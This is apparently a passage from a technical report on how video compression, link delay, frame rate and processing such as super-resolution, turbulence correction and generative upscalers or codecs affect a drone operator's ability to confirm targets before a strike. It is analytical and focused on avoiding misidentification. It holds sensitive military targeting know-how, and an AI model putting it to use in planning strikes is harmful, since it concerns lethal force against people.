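Raising the bit rate above about 512 kb/s helped little in most scenes. In near darkness, viewers identified only about 55 percent of carried objects and 83 percent of still ones even at 1,536 kb/s, probably because some of the detail was missing before the video reached the encoder. An engineer can therefore diagnose a poor feed by raising the bit rate. If identification improves, the encoder was the limit; otherwise, the problem lies with the camera, the light or the distance.

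In the far daylight scenes with still objects, each pixel covered about 2.3 centimetres, the same as with the example camera at 350 metres. That is almost the distance at which Adomeit's criteria give an even chance of naming a hand-held object. The viewers did much better than even, but they had colour video from a broadcast camera at ground level and only seven objects to choose from.

Viewers sometimes identified objects better in a smaller picture. For still objects in near darkness at 256 kb/s, they named 80 percent correctly when the picture had 352 by 288 pixels and 56 percent when it had 640 by 480. The researchers had no definite explanation. One possibility is that the smaller picture had three times as many bits per pixel and contained less of the noise that makes dark scenes take more bits to encode. In a repeat of the test, the scores were 62 and 53 percent, so the size of the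 gap is uncertain.

In the repeat study, *Recorded-Video Quality Tests for Object Recognition Tasks* (2011), 38 emergency responders could pause, rewind and step through the same clips. Almost all the results were statistically the same as for live viewing. According to the Department of Homeland Security, replaying helped somewhat with the most heavily compressed clips but did not make up for poor light, small objects or movement.

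### Does compression act like blur?

Range models such as the TTP metric can represent blur, but not the blocks and rounding that compression introduces. O'Shea, Jacobs and Espinola (2008), in *Effects of image compression on sensor performance*, therefore tested whether extra blur could stand in for compression. They measured how well observers performed tasks such as identifying targets in images compressed by two common methods, at two levels each. An added blur for each pixel accounted well for the loss in performance, and they calculated the blur each case required.

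An engineer can add such a blur to the model. At five kilometres, the example camera preserves 33 percent of the contrast in a pattern that repeats every 1.25 metres, and the pattern needs about 1.1 percent contrast in the scene to be visible. Suppose compression acts like a blur that preserves 60 percent (an invented figure) of the remaining contrast. The camera and compression together then preserve 20 percent of the original contrast, and the pattern needs 1.8 percent contrast in the scene to be visible.

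*On use of image quality metrics for perceptual blur modeling* (2018) examined the mathematics of a related method that estimates the blur from measures of image quality. In its experiments on standard images compressed with x.264, a widely used H.264 encoder, the blur stayed within well-behaved limits with only a small error, which supported the method as a credible tool.

Even so, blur and compression remove different things. Blur reduces a given pattern's contrast by the same fraction whether the pattern is strong or faint, but the rounding in compression can delete a faint pattern and leave a strong one almost untouched, as in the rows of eight pixels above.

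Bijl and de Vries (2009), in *Visual acuity and contrast sensitivity with compressed motion video*, found this difference in an experiment. They filmed triangles of different sizes and contrasts against a complex background, then either compressed the video with MPEG-2 equipment to 4, 2 or 1 Mb/s or left it uncompressed. The camera stood still or turned at one or two degrees per second, shifting the picture by about four or eight pixels per frame. Observers had to say which way each triangle pointed.

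The smallest triangle observers could read changed little under any combination of movement and compression, but their ability to read faint triangles fell sharply when the camera moved and compression was high. Bijl and de Vries suggest that MPEG-2 preserves fine detail at the expense of contrast. Ordinary blur would also have made the small triangles harder to read.

A feed can pass a test with a sharp black-and-white chart and still fail to show a vehicle slightly warmer than the road. The Johnson criteria depend on the finest visible pattern, so an engineer who measures that pattern at high contrast would miss most of this loss. Adding blur is still a useful correction for predicting average performance, as long as the encoder, bit rate, movement and target contrast resemble those in the experiment that produced the blur value. For a faint target and a moving camera, this correction may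 overstate the feed's quality.

### Ratings by image analysts

Other researchers have measured analysts' ratings of the video instead of counting their correct answers. In *Video data compression using MPEG-2 and frame decimation* (1999), Leachtenauer, Richardson and Garvin reduced video from unmanned aircraft to 6, 1.5 and 0.256 Mb/s, using either MPEG-2 or frame decimation (dropping frames). Experienced analysts rated the clips on the NIIRS scale and estimated how well they could do particular tasks. The researchers estimated that compression caused no loss at about 10 Mb/s. At low bit rates, dropping frames gave better results than MPEG-2.

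A lower frame rate leaves more bits for each frame. At 0.256 Mb/s, a 720 by 480 picture gets 0.02 bits per pixel at 30 frames per second and 0.7 at one frame per second. An analyst identifying the type of a parked truck loses little if the picture changes only once a second, but an operator who has to follow a person or steer the camera loses much more.

In *Loss of interpretability due to compression effects*, Young, Bakir and colleagues (2010) found that heavier compression produced more visible faults and lower Video-NIIRS ratings in the cases they measured.

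The loss depends on the compression method as well as the ratio. *Evaluation of the tactical utility of compressed imagery* (2002) tested three methods on still radar images at 50:1 and 100:1. With two of them, analysts found the compressed images only slightly less useful than the originals, with a small loss in counting and identifying vehicles. The third, standard JPEG, did worse. Because the images were still, the results are weak evidence about video at the same ratios.

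### What drone links carry

Military video links vary widely in bit rate. A Cubic (2020) data sheet lists rates from 0.2 to 45 Mb/s for a miniature transceiver that handles H.264 and MPEG-2 video. For video of 1280 by 720 pixels at 30 frames per second, that is 0.007 to 1.6 bits per pixel. MITRE, an American research organisation, describes a flight test in October 2008 in which an unmanned aircraft sent video over a 10.71 Mb/s link. If the video had the same format and filled the link, that was about 0.4 bits per pixel.

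The rate can also change during a flight. Kopansky, Chaudhry and colleagues note in *H.264 Format/Bitrate/Quality Tradeoff Study* (2010) that the amount of data an aircraft can send to the ground varies dramatically over short periods, so the link cannot always carry full resolution and frame rate. The figure on a data sheet is therefore weak evidence of what an operator saw at a given moment.

Large drones that fly beyond the horizon send their video by satellite, where capacity is expensive. The US Air Force's Predator and Reaper relied entirely on commercial satellites for this, according to *SATCOM Supply Versus Demand and the Impact on Remotely Piloted Aircraft ISR* (Baghal, 2016). A 2010 Air Force plan to increase daily patrols from 45 to 65 would have raised the required data rate by 600 percent, largely because of better sensors. Baghal warns that without more satellite capacity,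 even a successful patrol could lose valuable material because the aircraft could not send it.

Better cameras can make the shortage of bits worse. CorpWatch's *Drone, Inc*, a report by a campaign group, describes older drone cameras that sent 512 by 480 pixels and says that the Air Force has mostly replaced them with more advanced models. The U.S. Air Force's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2011) set out plans to fit the Predator with a high-definition camera and transmit its video. A 1280 by 720 picture has 3.75 times as many pixels as the older format, so each pixel gets about a quarter of the bits if the link is unchanged. The new camera still helps when the scene is still and well lit, but compression may remove much of the gain for a faint moving target.

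CorpWatch also states that a drone must transmit at 45 Mb/s for an analyst to tell whether someone is holding an object the size of an AK-47. Bit rate alone cannot determine this, because it also depends on the camera's distance. The viewers in the 2010 test identified most hand-held objects in daylight at a small fraction of that rate because the camera was close. From five kilometres, the example camera puts three pixels along a one-metre rifle, and no increase in link capacity would add more.

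Small drones use both digital and analogue video. Digital systems compress the picture as described above. Analogue systems, common on cheap drones that pilots fly through goggles, send an uncompressed television signal with at most 480 or 576 visible lines. As the signal weakens, the picture fills with snow and may tear or roll. This also hides faint objects, but the pilot can see that the picture is getting worse, and the receiver does not fill the gaps with material from earlier frames.

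Newer encoders give better picture quality at the same bit rate. In its 2023 study, the Range Commanders Council expects H.265 to improve quality by roughly a factor of two over H.264, so 2 Mb/s of H.265 video would look about as good as 4 Mb/s of H.264. In the study's test at 10:1, H.265 took about 12 times as long to encode the same video, a burden for a small aircraft without dedicated hardware. None of the observer experiments described here used H.265, and a gain in average picture quality does not guarantee the same gain for a faint figure that covers a few dozen pixels. Encoders that use neural networks need separate testing because they can add convincing detail that the camera never recorded.

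## How do delay and low frame rates affect a confirmation?

Compressing the video and sending it to a distant operator also takes time. Over a satellite link, the picture is typically between a quarter of a second and a second old when it arrives, and sometimes older. By then the people and vehicles in it may have moved, although the delay does not make the picture less sharp. A low frame rate has a similar effect, because each picture gets older on the screen until the next one replaces it.

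### Where the delay comes from

Engineers call the total delay from lens to screen glass-to-glass latency. It begins with the exposure, which can last up to 33 milliseconds (ms) at 30 frames per second. The encoder then compresses the frame, first waiting for later frames if it uses them for prediction. After the frame crosses the link, the receiver may hold it briefly so that uneven arrival does not make the video stutter. Decoding adds more time, and a 60 Hz screen redraws only every 17 ms.

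The total video delay can be very small on a short direct link. *Embodied Flight with a Drone* (2017) reports 48 ms for a camera and video goggles. *AirSwarm* (2025) reports an average video delay of 175 ms for a small drone hovering ten metres away, although commands took about 26 ms over the same Wi-Fi link. Most of the difference came from H.264 encoding and decoding and the link's limited capacity. For drones with 360-degree cameras, *UAV Immersive Video Streaming* (2023) attributes about 80 percent of the total delay to capturing, stitching and encoding the images.

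Distance matters much more with a satellite link. A geostationary satellite orbits about 36,000 kilometres up, so a signal takes at least 0.24 seconds to reach it and return to the ground, and a second satellite doubles that. Thirtyacre, in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat*, gives 0.25 to 1.0 seconds as the typical one-way delay for drones flown beyond the horizon. Thirtyacre's dissertation, *The Effects of Remotely Piloted Aircraft Command and Control Latency during Within-Visual-Range*, cites a calculated maximum of 1.67 seconds, excluding the Atlantic crossing, and anecdotal reports of up to 2.5 seconds for the MQ-9 Reaper.

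In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Division of Labor*, a Predator squadron commander describes a six-second satellite delay that kept crews in the United States from flying entire missions. That is far longer than the other figures, and it may include all the time between a command and its visible result.

A test of the complete path is more reliable than any of these general figures. Cauchi, Solida and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis of ITS-G5 and Cellular*, used a small lamp, a light sensor and a microcontroller to measure the delay from camera to screen. Bachhuber and Steinbach (2015), in *A System for High Precision Glass-to-Glass Delay Measurements in Video Communication*, measured this delay with a precision of half a millisecond. Software logs usually show a shorter delay. As *TeleMultiStream* (2026) explains for its own system,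 the log starts when the camera delivers a finished frame and ends when the software sends it to the display, so it misses the exposure time and the screen's own delay.

### How old the scene is

If the video is delayed by two seconds, a person walking at 1.4 metres per second is 2.8 metres from where the screen shows them, and a car travelling at 15 metres per second is 30 metres away from its displayed position. At a range of five kilometres, these distances would span about 8 and 90 pixels in the example camera's image.

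More delays follow before a weapon arrives. Suppose an operator identifies a man in one frame, then takes five seconds to check the surroundings and accept the nomination. The command takes one second to reach the aircraft, and the weapon flies for 20 seconds (all three figures are invented).

| Event | Time since the camera took the frame | Distance walked | Distance driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| The frame appears on the screen | 2 s | 2.8 m | 30 m |
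| The operator accepts | 7 s | 9.8 m | 105 m |
| The command reaches the aircraft | 8 s | 11 m | 120 m |
| The weapon arrives | 28 s | 39 m | 420 m |

The video keeps running while the operator decides, so the newest picture at the moment of acceptance is two seconds old. The weapon hits 23 seconds after that picture was taken. Someone who leaves a house 30 metres away just after the picture was taken can walk up to the man before the weapon arrives. The operator could not have seen this person approaching before accepting, however carefully they watched the feed. People have also entered the scene late in actual strikes.

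Reducing the video delay to 0.2 seconds would shorten the 23 seconds only to about 21, so latency seems to matter little compared with flight time. It matters more if the operator keeps watching and can still steer the weapon away. If steering away takes five seconds, the operator's reaction takes one, and the video and command delays add three, the operator cannot divert the weapon in time for anyone who appears less than nine seconds before impact. Cutting the video delay to 0.2 seconds and the command delay to 0.1 seconds would reduce that limit to 6.3 seconds.

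### A marker on the wrong person

Nominating software usually draws a box around its target. If the software calculates the box's position from one frame and the display draws the box on another, it can end up around someone else.

The software's computing time is often short. In *UAV Control with Vision-based Hand Gesture Recognition over Edge-Computing* (2025), three ordinary processors averaged 22 to 35 ms per frame. A pedestrian moves only five centimetres in 35 ms. But when the camera turns, the whole picture moves. If the example camera turns by one degree per second, the view shifts by nine pixels in 35 ms. At a distance of five kilometres, that is about three metres, so the box can miss a man who is standing still.

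Larger errors can occur when the video and the box's coordinates travel separately. Suppose coordinates from software on the aircraft arrive after half a second and the video arrives after two seconds, so the box is 1.5 seconds ahead of the picture. If three men are walking in a line about two metres apart and the software has nominated the second, the box appears around the first. The operator may correctly see that the first man has a rifle and accept, and the system applies that decision to the second man. If the coordinates arrive later than the video, the box falls on the third man.

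A system can avoid this by numbering every frame and drawing each box only on the frame it belongs to. This delays the video by tens of milliseconds while the software processes each frame, which makes little difference on a satellite link.

The operator's answer needs a reference of the same kind. If it contains only a screen position, the aircraft applies that position to a view three seconds newer, by which time a walking man has moved 4.2 metres. Sending the number the tracking software has given the man is safer, but only if the software has not since confused him with someone who crossed his path.

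### Pointing a camera at low frame rates

Jamming or a weak link can force a drone to send fewer frames. In a second experiment in their 1980 study, Agin and colleagues tested how well people could point a camera at reduced frame rates. Fifteen Hughes employees steered a simulated drone camera over aerial photographs. They had to find a bright rectangle, 1.5 times a tank's height and length, and then bring it under a crosshair. The table also shows how far a person and a car would move between frames.

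| Frames per second | Average time to find the rectangle | Walking person moves | Car moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 57 s | 0.2 m | 2 m |
| 1.88 | 71 s | 0.7 m | 8 m |
| 0.47 | 116 s | 3 m | 32 m |
| 0.12 | 155 s | 12 m | 125 m |

Agin and colleagues estimated that a real drone flying past would leave 93 seconds for the search. Within that time, people found the rectangle in 80 percent of trials at the highest frame rate and in 10 percent at the lowest. A wider field of view also shortened the average search, from 138 seconds at 5 degrees to 70 seconds at 15 degrees.

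How quickly and reliably people brought the rectangle under the crosshair depended heavily on the controls. Five people used a control that turned the camera faster the harder they pressed, and five used a switch that turned it in fixed steps. For the other five, the system cancelled out the aircraft's own motion and added symbols that showed where the camera was pointing and where the next frame would be centred. This third group took 6.7 seconds on average, compared with 60 seconds for the switch and 79 for the pressure control. It succeeded every time, even with one frame every eight seconds. At that frame rate, people succeeded 8 percent of the time with the switch and 21 percent with the pressure control, because they often steered the rectangle out of view.

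Good controls can therefore offset most of the steering problems that a low frame rate causes. But the rectangle never moved, and the symbols predicted only the camera's direction, so they would not have helped anyone follow a car that travels 125 metres between frames.

People's opinions of the controls were also misleading. They rated the pressure control slightly better than the switch at all but the lowest frame rate, although those who used the pressure control generally did worse at the lower rates.

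### More frames or sharper frames

When the bit rate is fixed, a designer must choose between more frames and more detail in each frame. Swartz, Wallace and colleagues tested this trade-off in *UAV Imagery Frame Rate and Resolution Requirements Study*, in which operators used video from real drone missions to detect, recognise and track military targets. Reducing either the frame rate or the resolution hurt performance. Frame rate mattered more for some measures and resolution for others, so no single setting suits every task.

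The US standards institute NIST compared two common high-definition formats that produce similar amounts of raw data. 1080p30 has 1920 by 1080 pixels at 30 frames per second (62 million pixels per second), and 720p60 has 1280 by 720 at 60 (55 million). In *Comparison of interpretability of 1080p30 and 720p60 motion imagery*, Fenimore, Yen and colleagues (2009) found that image analysts did not consistently prefer either format. Their preference depended on the target's size and movement. This agrees with the drone study, although a preference is weaker evidence than a count of correct answers.

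Below a certain frame rate, performance drops more clearly. In an earlier NIST experiment, described in *Perceptual Study of the Impact of Varying Frame Rate on Motion Imagery*, Fenimore, Irvine and colleagues asked nine viewers to detect or identify a faint computer-generated "bug" in 288 ten-second clips. Both tasks became significantly harder below 10 frames per second. Fast bugs were harder to detect than slow ones at one frame per second, but easier at 30. *Review of Low Frame Rate Effects on Human Performance* (Chen and Thropp, 2007) covered more than 50 studies and found strong support for a threshold of around 15 frames per second for many tasks. The threshold varies, though, and Kim and Kirollos (2026) report in *Effect of simulator frame rate on pilot training for high-speed fighter aircraft* that performance in some of those studies stopped improving at as few as five frames per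 second.

For a confirming operator, frame rate may matter most for keeping track of which person or vehicle is which. Robinson, Miller and colleagues had observers follow a person walking through a simulated town at different frame rates and resolutions, and scored whether each observer could tell where the person ended up (*Low- to mid-altitude temporal/spatial tracking requirements*, 2007). They later repeated the test with a vehicle that met others with similar infrared signatures (*Clutter effects on airborne tracking resolution requirements for urban vehicles*, 2010).

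This score measures an error that a recognition test misses, because an observer can recognise every figure as a man and still follow the wrong one. At one frame per second, a car travelling at 15 metres per second moves 15 metres between frames, so a similar car driving 15 metres behind it appears in the next frame where the first one was. At 0.47 frames per second, a walking man moves three metres between frames. If other equally blurred figures are within that distance, the observer can't tell from position alone which one he is.

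### Does delay matter only for steering?

Some evidence suggests that delay is a problem for steering aircraft and cameras but not for identification. In Thirtyacre's study of 348 simulated dogfights with 29 fighter pilots, a delay of 1.25 seconds lowered the pilots' scores in high-speed fights by 0.41 on a scale from −1 to 1. But a tank's type does not change during a delay, so an operator can still identify a T-72 from a picture that is two seconds old. If the tank is parked, extra delay can even improve the picture because it lets the encoder use later frames.

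The argument is much weaker for moving targets. Thirtyacre's dissertation describes a 2002 study of drones that mark ground targets with a laser, in which the marking error grew rapidly with delay and target movement. An operator may identify a vehicle correctly while the laser points at the road behind it. A person's status can also change faster than the picture, so a fighter who dropped his rifle and raised his hands a second ago still appears armed on a screen that is two seconds behind.

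Delay also affects identification indirectly, by making the camera harder to steer. An operator who is unsure what a man is carrying needs to zoom in, keep him in view and wait until he turns. A long delay slows each correction, and the man may walk behind a wall before the camera has a useful view of him.

A low frame rate can interfere with identification even when every frame is sharp. In *Effect of Image Update Rate on Moving-Target Identification Range*, Lindholm and Martin (1993) showed twelve fighter pilots computer-generated aircraft crossing a screen that refreshed 60 times a second. The pilots could tell an F-15, an F-16 and a MiG-29 apart at greater distances when the picture changed 60 times a second than when it changed 30 times. At the lower rate, the projector showed each picture twice, which tends to make viewers see a moving object doubled, with the two images separated by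 half the distance the object moves between pictures.

On a drone feed, a turning camera could have the same effect. If the example camera turns one degree per second at 30 frames per second, the two images of a vehicle nine pixels wide would be about four pixels apart, almost half the vehicle's width. Flat screens that keep each frame lit tend to smear moving objects instead, which also hides detail.

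Operators can partly allow for a delay if it is constant. Cauchi, Solida and colleagues note that remote operators cope better with small, stable delays than with highly variable ones. An operator who knows that the feed is two seconds behind can expect a car to be 30 metres further on, but not if the delay varies between half a second and three seconds. A frozen frame is worse, because it can look like a live picture of people standing still. Showing each frame's age beside the picture would let the operator tell the difference.

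## Can software make up for a poor picture?

Software can add real detail to a feed if the camera recorded that detail, for instance across several frames. If it has only one blurred image, it can fill in detail typical of similar images, but the resulting picture may be sharp and wrong. Software on the aircraft can also classify the target using better data than the operator receives, but the operator may then be unable to check the result.

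### Combining several frames

At five kilometres, each detector in the example camera averages the light from a patch of the scene 33 centimetres wide. In a hypothetical scene divided into strips half that wide and numbered from left to right, strip 4 has a brightness of 160 and every other strip has 100. In the first frame, one detector covers strips 3 and 4 and reads 130. A bright object in either strip, or a fainter one across both, would produce the same reading.

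By the second frame, the camera has drifted by half a detector. The detector that now covers strips 2 and 3 reads 100, so strip 3 is background and the object must be in strip 4. Software that lines up the two frames can place the object on a grid twice as fine as the camera's own, a technique called multi-frame super-resolution. Four frames are enough to double the resolution in both directions, according to the magazine Tech Briefs.

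The method fails if the camera drifts by exactly one pixel, because the detectors then measure the same patches again. In a test described by Laser Focus World, the natural shake of a hand-held camera produced suitable shifts. The researchers, from two US Army laboratories and NIST, found that the method substantially improved target discrimination.

Tests with military vehicles have also shown the gain. In *IR system field performance with superresolution*, Fanning, Miller and colleagues (2007) showed observers stills and clips of eight vehicles, taken with a prototype thermal camera, with and without processing. When the images were processed with a commercial program that combined super-resolution with other image processing, observers had a 50 percent chance of identifying a vehicle from about 19 percent farther away, and a 70 percent chance from about 34 percent farther away. For another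 camera with more widely spaced samples, their model predicted a gain of 45 percent.

Super-resolution cannot recover detail from every camera. *Characteristics of infrared imaging systems that benefit from superresolution reconstruction* explains that the benefit depends on the size and spacing of the detectors relative to the blur spot the lens produces. If the lens has already blurred the detail away, extra frames only sample the same blur more finely. The example camera preserves only 2 percent of the contrast in the finest pattern its detectors can register. Unless the display causes most of that loss, super-resolution would add little.

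People also do some of this combining themselves. Krapels, Driggers and Teaney (2005) found in *Target-acquisition performance in undersampled infrared imagers* that observers using undersampled infrared cameras did better when the camera or the target moved. An operator who watches moving video may therefore gain less from the software than one who has only a still.

Combining frames also lowers random noise, and averaging four frames halves it. But the software needs to run before the encoder, because where the encoder copies a patch from an earlier frame, the later frame contains no new measurement to combine.

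### Correcting for turbulent air

Turbulence distorts each frame differently, but most of the scene stays the same, so software can separate the distortion from the scene. *Evaluation of Turbulence Mitigation Methods* (van Eekeren, Huebner and colleagues, 2014) describes a method from TNO that lines up the frames and keeps the sharpest 10 to 50 from a window of 20 to 75. It then shifts small patches to cancel the local wobble, and calculates the sharp image most consistent with all the blurred ones.

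Researchers tested this on simulated video of a test chart of bars. A viewer picked the finest bars they could see, and the researchers converted the result into recognition distances for targets of two sizes.

| Turbulence | 3 m target, before and after | 5 m target, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5.1 km, 6.1 km (+18%) | 8.3 km, 10.4 km (+25%) |
| Moderate | 5.1 km, 5.9 km (+15%) | 8.3 km, 9.8 km (+18%) |
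| Strong | 3.4 km, 3.7 km (+10%) | 4.8 km, 5.6 km (+18%) |

For the smaller target, the correction helps least when air conditions are worst. The distances also depend on a viewer's judgment of what was barely visible, and the test used a printed chart, which does not move as a real target might.

Moving objects are difficult to restore. A window of 75 frames at 30 frames per second covers 2.5 seconds, in which a walking man moves 3.5 metres, or about ten pixels for the example camera at five kilometres. A second method in the same study, from the Fraunhofer institute IOSB, therefore separates moving objects from the background and restores each on its own. It can do this only if the object moves more than the turbulence makes it appear to move. In the examples, the software averaged about 100 frames to get the background. If a man stands still and slowly raises something in his hands, he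 could be averaged into the background, and what he is holding might fade.

The US Army's night-vision laboratory ran the kind of test that is useful to a confirming operator. Observers watched field video of people carrying hand-held objects and tried to identify weapons before and after software corrected the shimmer. A chart score cannot replace this test, because a chart has no moving arms that the software could mistake for shimmer. A drone looking steeply down has less to gain from the correction than a soldier's sight near the ground.

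Newer programs use neural networks for the same job. *Atmospheric turbulence mitigation in the deep learning era*, a critical review, treats the task as inference under uncertainty, not just enhancement. The distinction matters because a network that has learned what people and vehicles look like can fill in shapes that the air has hidden. *DMAT* (2025) links the correction to object-detection software. It notes that training both parts together in an earlier system of this type could worsen results because their training objectives conflicted. A picture tuned for a detector may also not suit a human operator.

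### Upscaling a single image

An upscaler that works from one image has too little information to recover the original, because many different sharp images would shrink to the same blurred one. *Hallucination Score* (2025) explains that older learned upscalers in effect average over these possibilities, which produces blur. Generative upscalers pick one of them, so the picture is sharp and detailed, but the detail may be completely wrong. They can change written text or turn one person's face into another's.

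If a missile support vehicle and a van look alike on the feed, an averaging upscaler would draw something between the two, and the operator could see that the picture was uncertain. A generative upscaler would draw a clear van or a clear missile vehicle, depending largely on its training pictures. One trained mostly on military vehicles might draw most vans as missile vehicles.

Processing cannot raise the feed's performance ceiling, because objects that look identical in the feed will still look identical afterward. An upscaler that makes random choices may produce different results, but the differences carry no information about the objects. Processing can still help a person get closer to the ceiling, as sharpening did for the soldiers in Vollmerhausen and Jacobs's experiments. A learned upscaler might do the same, but a fair test would have to count confident wrong answers as well as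 correct ones.

The usual measures of picture quality do not reveal invented detail. Ryou, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *VHA*, shrank 90 photographs from 512 by 512 pixels to 128 by 128, then had six generative programs enlarge them to their original size, turning each measured pixel into sixteen. At that rate, the example vehicle's 80 pixels would become 1,280, based on only 80 measurements. Two hundred people compared the results with the originals and rated the invented or altered content from 1 to 5.

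The best conventional measure correlated only 0.30 with these ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation for MUSIQ, a popular measure of how good a picture looks, was about zero. Ryou and colleagues then used a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, to generate questions about each picture and compare how well the original and the enlarged version supported the answers. This method's correlation was 0.65, and a faster network trained to imitate it reached 0.68. Both methods need the original for comparison, which an operator on the ground doesn't have.

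*Hallucination Score* defines errors in a way that tolerates invented texture if a viewer would not notice it as out of place. This is sensible for holiday photographs, but when an operator is confirming a target, the most dangerous error is an invented detail that looks as if it belongs, such as a rifle in a man's hands.

Infrared images are harder to upscale than ordinary photographs. Huang, Miyazaki and colleagues (2022) point to the images' low contrast, scarce fine detail and sensor noise in *Infrared Image Super-Resolution*. The program has less information to use, so more of the result has to come from the program's training.

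### Encoders that invent detail

Learned encoders bring the same problem into the video link. A neural network on the aircraft turns the picture into a short code, and another on the ground turns the code back into a picture. Training balances the number of bits against how closely the result matches the original and, in generative versions, how natural it looks. The more weight training puts on natural looks, the more freely the decoder can add detail that was not in the original.

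*A Taxonomy of Miscompressions* (Hofer and Böhme, 2024) introduced the word "miscompression" for a change of meaning caused by such an encoder. In one example, the number 2264-7668 came out as 2254-7664. The wrong digits were clearly legible, and text-recognition software also misread the number. In a conventional JPEG file of the same size, the digits were hard to read, so a viewer could tell not to rely on them. In other pictures, a car's lit brake lights appeared unlit and people in a park were missing.

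These errors are common at low bit rates. In *Challenging Cases of Neural Image Compression* (Hofer and Böhme, 2025), three trained people searched compressed versions of 1,563 photographs and marked 18,019 changes of meaning. At about 0.25 bits per pixel, 47 to 69 percent of the images had at least one, depending on the encoder. At about 0.75 bits, the share was 3 to 26 percent. The 3 percent came from an encoder without generative parts, though a higher bit rate may also have helped it. Hofer and Böhme had removed photographs that were unlikely to contain such errors, so the rates for ordinary pictures would be lower. The three searchers often disagreed about what counted as a change of meaning.

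At the lower setting, the marked areas averaged 41 to 54 pixels on a side. The example vehicle measures about 13 by 6 pixels, so a typical-sized error could cover the whole vehicle.

People interpret these errors differently from conventional damage. In *When the Codec Hallucinates* (Hofer and Böhme, 2026), 115 students compared original photographs with compressed versions. On a six-point scale, they rated miscompressed pictures about one step more likely to cause misunderstandings than the other versions. They also rated the differences about one step more likely to be deliberate edits and 0.7 steps less likely to be uncontrollable distortion. In one scene, a crowd became unrecognisable and people on the grass disappeared. Even with the original beside it, which an operator does not have, 15 percent of viewers noticed no difference.

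Video codecs show similar failures. *A Spatiotemporal Semantic Importance-Guided Unified Compression and Editing Framework for AI-Generated Videos* (2026) found that existing generative codecs often reconstructed textures and scenery well but changed people's faces. The changes may vary by race. According to Hofer and Böhme, *Gone With the Bits* (2025) found that learned encoders tended to make African-American faces look more Caucasian, while Caucasian faces largely kept their features.

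*Rethinking Generative Image Compression at Extremely Low Bitrates* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) presents an encoder that can compress a 256 by 256 pixel picture to 16 bits. The decoded picture still shows recognisable, natural-looking things. With fewer bits, it stays about as recognisable but resembles the original less and less. Sixteen bits can distinguish only 65,536 different pictures, so a convincing truck in the decoded picture is very weak evidence about the vehicle on the road.

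*ReGenVC* (2026) rebuilds video in real time from a reference frame and people's poses, using at most about 50 kilobytes for three seconds, or roughly 0.13 Mb/s. This is a fifteenth of the example link's data rate. If a man picks up a rifle after the reference frame and the link then carries only his pose, the decoder receives no direct information about what he is holding.

Some evidence also favours learned encoders. *Implications of neural compression to scientific images* (2025) found that they preserved meaning better than JPEG at similar bit rates. *GVCC* (2026) tested a generative video codec on text, colours and faces. Text came through almost unchanged. Faces scored 0.86 on average for similarity to the original, and 0.77 at worst, on a scale where 1 means identical. But the text was high-contrast, and the tests used only a few videos.

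A learned encoder could thus make fewer errors than H.264 and still be worse for confirmation. Suppose H.264 hides the deciding detail in 30 of 100 pictures, but operators can see that it is missing and ask for another look. If a learned encoder gets 90 pictures right and produces a convincing but wrong detail in the other 10, it makes fewer errors, but operators have no reason to question those 10. Most feeds still use conventional encoders, so the evidence on learned ones is mainly useful for deciding what buyers should test before they switch.

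### Sharp targets and blurred surroundings

An encoder can also use more of its bits for the parts of the picture that seem important. *Salience-Based Compression* (Isnardi, Kopansky and Chai, 2012) describes software that detects and tracks notable features, keeps them sharp and blurs everything else before an ordinary encoder compresses the video. This cut the bit rate of typical aerial surveillance video by up to a factor of four.

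The choice of what is important also determines what the operator can check. If the software misses a child beside a vehicle, it blurs the child, so the operator may miss the child too. Blurred surroundings can also hide evidence that a nomination is wrong, such as a market stall next to the "weapons cache" or a second, identical van that nobody has marked.

Where the link can carry the full video, an encoder can keep a target sharp with little loss to the rest of the picture. A region of 64 by 64 pixels makes up 0.44 percent of a 1280 by 720 picture. If the encoder gives it ten times the average number of bits per pixel, the region takes 4.4 percent of the data, and the rest of the picture keeps about 96 percent of what it had. Designers who blur the surroundings heavily do so to fit the video through a narrower link.

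### When the software has the better picture

Software on the aircraft can work with the sensor's data before any of this compression. Suppose a 14-bit infrared camera records a vehicle as 40 levels warmer than the road. If each shade on the operator's screen covers 64 of those levels, the vehicle and the road can come out as the same grey. The nominating software may still have picked up the difference easily, in which case the operator sees a box labelled "vehicle" around what looks like empty road.

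In that situation the operator cannot check the feature that led to the nomination. They can still check whether a vehicle could plausibly be there, for example by seeing whether the box lies in a river. But accepting the nomination means trusting the label, and an operator who rejects it because nothing is visible may be rejecting a correct one. A diagram of which pixels influenced the software would not help if the feed has lost the differences between those pixels.

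If the recognition software runs on the ground instead, it has to work from the compressed picture too. In a 2005 experiment, described in *Estimating performance limits for automatic target recognition in compressed video*, Kerekes, Vijaya Kumar and Sims took infrared video of tanks, personnel carriers and trucks, filmed from an approaching helicopter, and compressed it with H.264 at ratios of up to 65:1. Their programs, which compared each frame with stored templates, generally did as well at 6:1 as on the original video, and sometimes slightly better, but did much worse at the highest ratios.

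Those results come from programs that predate the neural networks now used for this work. The test also favoured the programs, because the templates came from every other frame of the same film. Newer software can also fail on compressed pictures. In an example from *Diff-ICMH* (2025), recognition software labelled a bird as a person after a learned encoder had compressed the image.

Access to the original data does not guarantee a correct answer either. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (Bouwmans, Zakharova and colleagues, 2026) reviews 1,035 papers on finding infrared targets that often cover only a few pixels. It concludes that no current method handles all the main difficulties at once, and that many are hard to run with the limited computing power on small drones. It also criticises how researchers test these methods, because the usual scores measure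 the result but not how hard the input was.

In 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues found that neural networks could beat people at recognizing objects in distorted pictures when the networks had trained on that exact type of distortion, but did very poorly on other types. In a 2021 comparison, the best networks matched or beat people on most of the distortions tested, although the people saw each picture only briefly. The tests used photographs of everyday objects, so they do not show whether people or networks would do better with a nine-pixel vehicle in infrared. The 2021 study also found that people and networks tended to get different pictures wrong. This is encouraging for confirmation, because one can catch some of the other's mistakes if the picture has enough detail for both.

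### Getting the operator a better look

The least demanding way to narrow the gap is to send the operator a small piece of the original data. The table shows how much of a 2 Mb/s link this would take with the example camera, uncompressed at 14 bits per pixel.

| What the aircraft sends | Area covered at 5 km | Data | Time on the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-out of 64 by 64 pixels | 21 by 21 m | 0.06 Mb | 0.03 s |
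| One cut-out of 128 by 128 pixels | 43 by 43 m | 0.23 Mb | 0.11 s |
| One full frame | 214 by 161 m | 4.3 Mb | 2.2 s |
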